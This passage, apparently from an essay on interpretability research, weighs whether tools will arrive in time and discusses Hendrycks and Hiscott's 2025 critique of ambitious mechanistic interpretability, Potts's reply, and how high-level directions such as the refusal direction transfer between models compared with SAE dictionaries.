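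Needing the tools urgently doesn't mean they will arrive in time. More money mostly shortens $T$ in the condition above, and mainly for work that teams can do in parallel. Extra researchers will help less if the remaining work is a sequence of hard conceptual steps. Less frequent releases would raise $I$ directly, but developers might then change more between releases, which would raise $R$.

Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott rejected the ambitious programme in 2025. They argued that large networks are complex systems whose behaviour people can't reduce to a mechanism small enough to follow, and that years of work had delivered little. They preferred to study high-level representations. Potts answers sceptics in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025) by pointing to rapid technical innovation and a fast-growing number of successes. Hendrycks and Hiscott's complexity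 argument is stronger against complete accounts than against partial ones, and most of the field's successes so far are partial.

Some of the evidence on reuse favours Hendrycks and Hiscott's alternative, high-level study. High-level directions, such as the one for refusal, have carried over between models much better than SAE dictionaries have. But researchers found the refusal direction by comparing requests they already knew to be harmful or harmless. High-level study therefore works best for properties that people can name before they look, a weakness it shares with the pragmatic approach.
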